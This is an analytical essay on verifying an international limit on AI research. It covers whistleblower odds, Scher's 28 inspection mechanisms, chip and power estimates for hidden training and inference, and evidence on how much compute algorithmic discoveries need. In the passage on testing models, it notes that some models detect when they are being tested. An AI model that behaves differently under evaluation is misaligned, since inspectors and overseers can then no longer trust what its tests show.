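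Even a company that cooperates with an outside assessment may guard this information closely. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Some of this material was difficult even to describe without giving it away. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk without that evidence. But much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and a rival government might not accept a verdict based on evidence it could not see.

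Companies may still let selected outsiders see a great deal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. This could work well for a domestic rule, where the evaluators and the company are subject to the same courts. It is much less clear that Anthropic or the American government would give such access to inspectors China had helped choose.

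Daley expects these difficulties to reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents within the other country cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools can make this worse, since a tool that finds more violations may also extract more secrets from the same data.

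*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that this trade-off makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, but argues that controls on superintelligence could succeed under less favorable conditions. That seems reasonable if governments believe a race would end badly even for the winner, since they might then tolerate more exposure. A government that expected to win safely would have less reason to accept it. In either case, governments would have to reveal more under a treaty that relied on a research limit than under one that relied on a cap alone.

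### Fewer people who could report a violation

Forbidden research is hard to recognize from the outside, so insiders become more important. Scher recommends secure channels for anonymous reports, and perhaps rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

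A small group gives this system fewer chances to work. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. Then

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of people. With 287 people, the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, the chance is 94 percent. With 100 it is 63 percent, and with 20 it is 18 percent. Twenty people would fall just short of the 20 percent needed for deterrence in the earlier example. The 1 percent is invented, and a state could lower it by choosing loyal people, so a small project would benefit twice.

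Few people can currently do this work. Scher's estimates range from thousands (counting only technical staff at leading AI companies) to tens of millions (counting all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies), and tens of thousands seems reasonable to him. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many specialists, notice if a group of them stopped publishing or changed jobs, and interview some of them.

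AI agents could reduce the number of people a project needs, and with it the number of potential whistleblowers. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, The Rundown AI reported. That trade was hypothetical, and a team that made it would still have 60 percent of its potential whistleblowers. If agents could do nearly all the research, a handful of people might run the project, and they would not have to be well-known AI researchers.

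A large training site would still need many people to build and maintain it, but a cluster of 100 chips would need only a few technicians.

### What checkers could try

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research limit or making violations less likely. He groups them by target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Need monitored chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | No |
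| Declared organizations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research | No, but inspectors must know the organization |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reading agents' work, allowing only approved models | Yes |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Protecting model weights and research methods | Not directly |

The eight mechanisms aimed at secret projects rely mostly on people and records. Intelligence services could look for unusual hiring or AI chip rentals, and police could run sting operations. Researchers usually keep records of their experiments, which a search warrant might uncover. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find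 secret projects. He also thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

Inspectors at least know where to find declared organizations, and could work there full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at every power plant since 1978. Organizations could register research plans in advance and submit results before publication, and several employees from different divisions could sign statements that they knew of no forbidden work. Scher considers such statements easy to collect but useless against a highly competent violator. Two of the twelve mechanisms concern research on better chips. Inspectors could work with the few companies that supply chip-design software and the few that manufacture advanced chips.

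Inspectors could also test an organization's models for improvements that its permitted work cannot explain. They would be looking for the results of forbidden research, so they would not have to read every document. However, they would need access to the models, and nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the compute, data and methods used to build it. Some models also detect when they are being tested. Scher concludes that an unexpected improvement would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

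All five mechanisms for declared chips require inspectors to monitor them. Inspectors could review training runs for unfamiliar methods, check the training data, look for signs of forbidden experiments, read what agents write, or restrict the chips to approved models. A list of approved models would probably be safer than a list of banned ones, because it is hard to prove that a model cannot do AI research. Inference needs so few chips that Scher thinks reading agents' work would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually every relevant cluster. The technology for checking what chips are doing also needs substantial development, whereas governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews fairly easily.

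The remaining three mechanisms try to prevent violations. Governments could stop developers from building models that can automate AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5 percent of the training data and testing the finished model. They could also keep existing models of this kind from spreading, and protect the best research methods and data. A violator would need both unmonitored chips and a capable model, so securing the model's weights could stop a project that had already obtained the chips. But Scher doubts that companies could keep weights safe from a well-resourced state.

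Several of the mechanisms would be very intrusive for people. Researchers might have to use work computers that record their activity, leave personal devices outside secure offices or take lie-detector tests of doubtful accuracy. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. Inspectors could record everything an agent wrote, stop it mid-task or ban the model, none of which they could readily do to a human researcher. If AI did most research on monitored chips, a research limit might therefore become easier to enforce there than it is now. Scher thinks secret data centers would remain the hardest problem, because their owners could use them to run the agents and test the agents' ideas.

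## The reply that software progress must show up as compute

A better training method has no effect until somebody tests it, trains a model with it and uses that model, and each of these steps takes chips. People who reason this way conclude that governments need not read anyone's research, because keeping track of the chips also limits what a secret discovery can achieve.

Larsen and Dean offer a recent version of this view in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They argue that a rule can slow AI only by reducing an input, such as compute or labor, or by making developers use their inputs less efficiently. Under their proposal, AI companies would log every job on their chips, an independent auditor would check the logs, and a cap would limit the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. That share includes experimenting on algorithms and data, training better models,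 and running agents that help with either. In their illustrative example, the share falls from 64 percent of a company's compute to 19 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year, though they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

The auditor would still have to judge which jobs count, and Larsen and Dean admit they cannot give a precise definition. A mistake would matter less than under a ban, because one misjudged job barely changes a company's percentage. The bigger weakness, which Lifland (2026) describes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, is that a violator can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. So the reply depends on how many hidden chips each step would take.

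### From an idea to a model in use

The table follows a new method through five stages. The training figures assume, as before, that an H100 reaches 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed.

| Stage | Example | Hardware | What a checker might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1,000 agents propose methods and write code | 100 H100s | Missing chips, if the records are complete |
| Small test | 10²¹ operations | 8 H100s for under 4 days | Almost nothing |
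| Large test | 10²³ operations | 290 H100s for 10 days | Missing chips, or an unexplained job at a declared site |
| Training the successor | 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 H100s for 100 days | Missing chips, a 40-megawatt site, many staff |
| Use | Anything from a few copies to a public service | 16 to more than 50,000 H100s | Depends on who uses the model |

Defenders of the reply can concede that ideas and small tests are nearly impossible to detect. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. The defenders' case rests on large tests, which matter because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.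 A researcher with a few chips might well discard it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that limits on compute therefore make it harder to find better methods as well as to use them, although Davidson expects this to slow software-only acceleration only slightly.

Training the successor is the easiest stage to detect, but a more efficient training method makes it harder to detect. If the method is ten times as efficient, a model that used to take 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵, which 2,900 H100s can do in 100 days on about 4 megawatts. If it is 100 times as efficient, 290 H100s and 0.4 megawatts are enough, and a checker looking for the chips and power that the old method needed could miss the run.

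Some improvements skip this stage. Better scaffolding or more time on each problem can make an existing model more useful without retraining. *The Closing Window* notes that if running a model for longer made it dangerous, governments might have to monitor inference too. But if running it longer took a great deal of compute, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

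### How many chips a finished model needs

Training happens once, but a company needs chips for as long as people use the model. The number of chips depends on how much text the model has to produce.

In the smallest case, memory sets the minimum number of chips. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs 13 chips. Two standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the text the model is working on, and together would draw about 22 kilowatts.

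A public service is the other extreme. OpenAI had 400 million weekly users in early 2025. Suppose that each of them receives 20,000 tokens a week, or about 15,000 words, from a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token:

- text per second = 400 million × 20,000 ÷ 604,800 ≈ 13 million tokens
- operations per second = 13 million × 2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸
- H100s at 10 percent of top speed ≈ 26,000

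Demand rises and falls during the day, so the company might keep twice as many chips, or about 53,000.

| Use | Tokens per second | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few copies | A few hundred | 16 | 0.02 megawatts |
| 1,000 agents | 50,000 | 100 | 0.14 megawatts |
| 10,000 agents | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100,000 agents | 5 million | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 400 million weekly users | 13 million on average | 53,000 | 74 megawatts |

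The figure of 20,000 tokens is a guess, and the true number of chips could easily be five times higher or lower. Either way, the service needs hundreds of times as many chips as 1,000 agents do. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces as much text in a week as 1,500 of these users receive, so 1,000 agents produce only as much as 1.5 million users receive.

Nobody could hide the public service, because it needs a large data center, it has customers, and anyone can sign up and test what the model can do. A workforce of 100,000 agents would also leave a large gap in the chip records. With 1,000 agents, the gap would be 100 chips, and a few copies would fit on 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters.

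A checker cannot tell what a data center is doing from its size. The 53,000 chips behind the public service could instead run about 530,000 research agents, and the building would look the same from above. At declared sites, inspectors could try to confirm that the chips ran only permitted models. Lui (2026) supports work on such checks in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* but warns against relying on them alone.

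The reply is therefore strongest for commercial use, where revenue grows with the number of users. A government that wanted a model for research or hacking might need only a few hundred copies. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments could restrain training much more easily than inference. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once it exists, its owner cannot prove that every copy has been deleted.

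### Whom better algorithms help most

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make another version of the reply in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They accept that better methods spread, but argue that these methods do the most for whoever has the most compute. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. It rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training a program to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

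As algorithms become more efficient, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose a leader can afford 10²⁶ operations and a smaller developer 10²⁴, and better algorithms make every operation count for 100 times as much. The smaller developer can now match the leader's old model. But the leader can now train a model that would once have taken 10²⁸ operations, so it is still ahead by a factor of 100.

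So the largest spenders usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. A government that watches them gets a warning and can prepare defenses before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues claim only that such oversight can address the most severe risks for a time. They also note that the leader's advantage shrinks when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute can no longer improve them much. Diminishing returns can also shrink the advantage, even without a hard ceiling. And a smaller developer can avoid the cost of training entirely if the leader publishes its weights or someone steals them.

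Later evidence supports both effects. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The compute behind the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in algorithms made each operation only 7.5 times as effective.

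Algorithms mattered much more at lower scores. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent, after adjusting for guesses, fell by a factor of 50, from about 450 days on eight H100s to nine days. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the factor was close to 8,000. Some of these gains may depend on other people's compute, because the analysis counts only the operations used to train the model itself, and small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones. Even so, an ability that once took a cluster large enough for a checker to notice may soon take a single server.

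More recent figures from Anthropic give less support to the view that compute drives the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Mertens and colleagues studied many developers up to early 2025, while Kaplan described one company's newer models, so both could be right about the period they covered.

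In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the Anthropic figure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to matter. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. That correction is fair, but the worry remains because satellites could easily miss even a run of 10²⁶ operations if it used Nvidia's Rubin chips.

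Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) challenge the leader's lasting advantage in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They start from a standard formula for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is the training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, so each tenfold increase helps less than the last. Suppose two developers both start by spending $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply C by 3.9 each year for both, but one developer also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. By this formula, the gap in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the other developer.

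If small differences in loss mean small differences in ability, a modest hidden cluster would eventually produce nearly the best models in the world. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that small differences in loss do mean this. Their formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and they doubt that it holds for models that learn by trial and reward or generate their own training data. A slight advantage can also be decisive when models compete directly. Gundlach and colleagues compared real models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute. The results were inconclusive, but if anything the gap between larger and smaller models seemed constant or widening.

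A treaty would also change the assumptions behind the Pilz argument. In the basic version, everyone receives each improvement, and the leaders stay ahead because they apply it to more compute. Under a training-run cap and a research limit, the leaders would have agreed to stop, and a violator would keep its discovery secret and be the only one to benefit from it. Governments therefore could not count on seeing a dangerous capability in a monitored laboratory first.

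### The case for chips after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI still needed so many chips. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of its earlier model V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent.

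Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, replied in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that chips mattered as much as ever. The $5.6 million figure excluded hundreds of earlier experiments, the later refinement of the model and the cost of serving users. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, a hedge fund, had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The 20,000 strongest of these chips could have completed the V3 run in six days. Even an unusually efficient developer seems to have owned far more hardware than its most famous training run required.

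DeepSeek also ran short of capacity when the public started using it. It had outages and had to temporarily stop accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of chips far more likely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

Efficiency did not reduce demand for chips either. The price of renting H100s from Amazon rose after DeepSeek published its methods, and the largest American buyers announced nearly 50 percent more spending for 2025. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When a resource does more for each dollar, people may find enough new uses for it that they buy more. American companies could also apply DeepSeek's methods on their own much larger clusters, as Pilz and colleagues would predict.

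This is good evidence that a country needs many chips to have a competitive AI industry. Much of it does not apply to a secret project, which has no public users to serve and no reason to publish its methods. The evidence about the hundreds of experiments still applies, because a secret project would have to run experiments too.

### Reviewing monitored training for new methods

Scher's proposal builds on the draft treaty's rule that large monitored runs may use only approved methods. A violator with only a small secret cluster could discover a new method but would want a bigger cluster to train a full model with it, and inspectors would know about nearly all of the large ones. Inspectors would therefore require the owners of monitored clusters to submit their training code, either for every run or for those above a certain size, and would check that each method was already known or had no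 bearing on frontier AI.

Inspectors would look for the results of forbidden research, as they would when testing finished models, so they would not have to find the laboratory. Scher considers this one of the most valuable of his 28 mechanisms because it could keep secret projects from scaling up their discoveries on the world's largest clusters.

This reply would work best when the violator has far too few chips of its own for the training run. Sixteen H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so their owner would have a strong reason to risk using a monitored cluster. They would need only two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's strict threshold. If the new method were ten times as efficient, those two years would produce a model that used to take 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

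The review can also fail at monitored sites. Progress can come from better training data as well as new code, and Scher expects data improvements to be hard to detect. Reviewers would also need a complete list of known methods, including companies' trade secrets, or they would mistake old secret methods for new discoveries.

None of this helps if discovery and training both happen entirely on hidden chips, which Scher acknowledges the review cannot reach. Inspectors would again have to look for missing chips, and a more efficient method would require hiding fewer of them.

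### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement is about how much compute it takes to discover the best methods. If researchers can find and confirm them on a few servers, a violator can hide all of the research. But if they need repeated tests of 10²³ operations or more, chip records have a reasonable chance of exposing the work.

The two sides also differ over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes the caveat that distillation can reproduce a leading model's abilities at much lower cost but does less to extend what AI can do. If that is right, a secret project could catch up without a large training run but would need one to get ahead. If distillation can do more to extend AI's abilities, the project might never need a run large enough for others to notice.

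Finally, they disagree about how long visible limits hold. Hardly anyone disputes that training a leading model today takes more chips than a small group could hide. But every gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed, and the reply fails once that number is small enough for inspectors to miss.

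## How much compute it takes to discover better algorithms

Meta and DeepSeek built two leading open models largely from published methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reviewed the original papers and found that a single modern server could have run the experiments behind about half of those methods. This makes it harder for a checker to detect research by looking for missing chips. However, the newer methods took far more compute than the older ones, and some of the most valuable methods achieve little until somebody uses them in a large training run.

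### What past discoveries used

Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations in pre-training that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it and estimated the total number of operations needed to train every model in the paper. Where the paper gave enough detail, he also recorded the combined top speed of the chips used.

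| Innovation | Purpose | Year | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | Basic design of most language models | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 3.5 hours |
| PTD-P | Divides training among thousands of chips | 2021 | Almost none | 480 | Needs more chips |
| FlashAttention | Makes the Transformer faster and less hungry for memory | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 2 days |
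| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance the size of a model against the amount of text | 2022 | 10²³ | Not given | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ | Not given | 4 years |

The last column assumes, as before, that a chip reaches 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed. The Transformer's inventors used a machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

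Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A checker cannot reliably find clusters of eight H100s, so researchers could make discoveries that need no more than eight H100s without leaving any trace in the chip records.

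Nine of the 36 algorithms took almost no operations to discover. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could check that the results were right without training a whole model. But several needed hundreds of chips, because they are ways to divide training among many machines. That doesn't help inspectors much, since a violator with only a few chips has little use for such methods.

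In Barnett's table, 15 of the 18 innovations that took 10²¹ operations or fewer date from 2022 or earlier. Of the eight innovations from 2024, only one took fewer than 10²² operations. The median for that year is about 1.2 × 10²³, which would take 14 months on eight H100s. The result about hardware does not reflect this shift toward more compute, because the table has no hardware figures for any of the eight.

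Excluding the nine innovations that took almost no operations, Barnett estimates that the operations used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year and the hardware grew 2.14-fold. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's strict threshold for a training run, and about 1,000 H100s. If chip records were complete, a hidden cluster of that size would leave a gap in them.

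The projection is rough because the plausible range for annual growth in operations is 1.86-fold to 3.38-fold, which compounds to between 6-fold and 39-fold over three years. The projection is also based on what researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Barnett found that groups with more hardware used more operations. Under a strict limit, he expects researchers to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets, and a violator would have good reason to do the same.

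His figures may also be too low, because they cover only the experiments in the final papers and leave out failed attempts and many of the later tests at larger scale. This omitted work can use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

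Failures matter most for the discoveries that take the most compute. If researchers try ten ideas for each one that works, and each failure uses as much compute as the success, finding the Transformer would take 4 × 10²⁰ operations, which is still less than two days on eight H100s. Finding the Chinchilla scaling laws would take 10²⁴ operations, or about ten years on the same server.

The list also omits secret methods from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all post-training methods. Barnett noted that post-training generally used much less compute than pre-training at the time, so finding better post-training methods may have taken less compute too. He warned that this could change as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

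### Methods that pay off only at scale

The compute used to make a discovery is a poor guide to its value. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT paper, investigates where that factor came from.

The researchers began with small models and swapped modern components for older ones to measure how much more compute the models needed. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the modern components made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that dominated language modeling before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. From other studies, the researchers estimated that innovations they could not test, such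 as better training data, added less than another factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore account for a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

Next they trained models of different sizes to see which gains grew. The improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size. The advantage of the Transformer over the LSTM did grow, from a factor of 7.9 when the models had to reach an easy target to 29 when they had to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 10²² operations, gave a factor of 352 for the switch to Transformers. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which also help more in larger runs, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else came to about 2.6:

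352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Because the gains multiply, the researchers used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent.

This total depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, which would shrink the gap. The reconstruction stops at 2023, includes no experiments on training data, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The finding that the gap widens with scale is better supported than the figure of 352.

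If future methods follow the same pattern, a violator with a small cluster would get much less from them than a leading company could. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

ability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing without more training compute. If algorithms worked this way, governments that limited training compute would also limit what secret research could achieve.

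They also caution against counting on this, because researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs as a result of their employers building ever larger clusters. If compute had been scarce, they might have looked for methods that made better use of small runs, as many university groups do today. Economists call this directed technical change. The MIT results describe the algorithms that people found while compute was growing quickly, and a treaty that stopped this growth would change which algorithms were worth looking for.

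Some evidence suggests that small training runs are enough to make some algorithmic progress. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several published improvements on small language models. Combined, the improvements they expected to help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Those they expected to need scale made the smallest models worse than the baseline, but the gap closed as the models grew. They concluded that hardware restrictions could slow progress but not prevent all of it.

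Barnett's results and the MIT results are compatible, because finding a method can take little compute even if benefiting from it takes a great deal. The Transformer is the clearest example, as its inventors needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A secret group could make a discovery like this on one server. The Transformer's advantage was also obvious immediately. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the best earlier English-to-French translation system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, while a Transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 23 times fewer.

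The Chinchilla scaling laws took far more compute to discover than the Transformer, at about 10²³ operations, or some 2,600 times as many. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow just as quickly. The two recipes work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, and the difference appears only in bigger runs. Inspectors would have a much better chance of noticing a project on that scale, at least if it had to finish within weeks.

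Later researchers traced part of the original error to details of the small experiments, which suggests that more careful ones might have caught it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are much more informative than most researchers believe. They found regular patterns in models with 4 million weights, each of which trains in under an hour on one chip, although critics usually say such patterns appear only above about 100 million weights. Small models are, however, very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The pattern was invisible when the researchers tried 4 or even 16 combinations of settings at each size, but it was accurate when they tried 256.

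Lourie and colleagues tried the approach on an old question about the Transformer, whether to normalize the numbers passing through each layer before or after the layer's main calculation. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". They reached the same answer with about 1,500 training runs, none on a model with more than 134 million weights. Together the runs used about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion weights. If each of those larger runs used 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio, the total would be roughly 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about two days on eight H100s.

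A violator could learn a lot this way, but not everything. The predictions held when the researchers extended them to models about ten times larger, but became unreliable beyond that. Under one way of fitting the results, normalizing afterward even appeared to work better at sizes nobody had tested. The approach also works only for changes to the model. When the training data changes, a lower loss no longer reliably means a more capable model, so small experiments are much less useful for predicting which data would be best for a large one. Research on data may therefore need bigger experiments than research on model design, which would give checkers a better chance of noticing it.

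### Replacing experiments with researchers

A violator short of chips for experiments might try to compensate with more researchers, especially if AI agents can do the work. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

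K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labor, human or AI. Both equal 1 for a leading company today, so its pace is also 1. The two factors of ½ give compute and labor equal weight. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily compute and labor can replace each other. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of compute limits progress no matter how much labor there is.

To find the limit when ρ is −0.2, hold K at 1 and let L grow. L^(−0.2) is the same as 1 divided by the fifth root of L, so it shrinks toward zero, and the formula becomes:

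pace = (½)^(1/−0.2) = (½)^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32

Even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress only about 30 times as fast. The limit changes enormously with small changes in ρ.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with a million times the labor | Limit with today's compute | Limit with a thousandth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.006 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 | 0.03 |
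| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None | None |

Governments can take little reassurance from these limits when a company has a large cluster. A year of progress takes 11 days at 32 times the normal pace, and about nine weeks even at 5.7 times.

The last column is more relevant to a secret project. The limit is proportional to compute, so a group with a thousandth of a leading company's chips has a thousandth of its limit. If ρ is −0.2, the group could never move faster than about 3 percent of the company's present pace, however many researchers it had. If ρ is −0.1, it could match that pace with enough researchers. By keeping hidden clusters small, inspectors would strictly limit secret research in the first case but achieve much less in the second.

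Nobody knows ρ for AI research. Forethought reports that estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, based on American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only acceleration would soon run out. Forethought considers a value between −0.2 and 0 more likely. Factory studies typically cover modest changes in the number of workers, while automated research could multiply labor by thousands. They also don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Researchers can sometimes replace a large experiment with a small one, which has no equivalent in a factory.

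Forethought adds that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that the compute they need grows along with those runs. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the world has enough chips for fewer such experiments than before, yet progress has not slowed. That is a fair point, but the MIT results suggest another explanation. Efficiency may have kept improving because training runs were growing, and a cap would remove that source of gains.

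Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the trade-off directly. They collected figures on staff, pay, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more compute per researcher. The size of this response is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, which corresponds to a ρ above zero, the two replace each other easily, while a value below 1 means that progress needs both.

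Two versions of the same model gave opposite answers. In the first, progress depends on the total amount of research compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper and companies bought far more of it, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. In the second, progress depends on the number of experiments as large as the company's main training runs. These experiments became more expensive as the runs grew, but companies kept paying for them, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

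Neither answer deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, and its staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but a gap this large still casts doubt on the assumed ratio.

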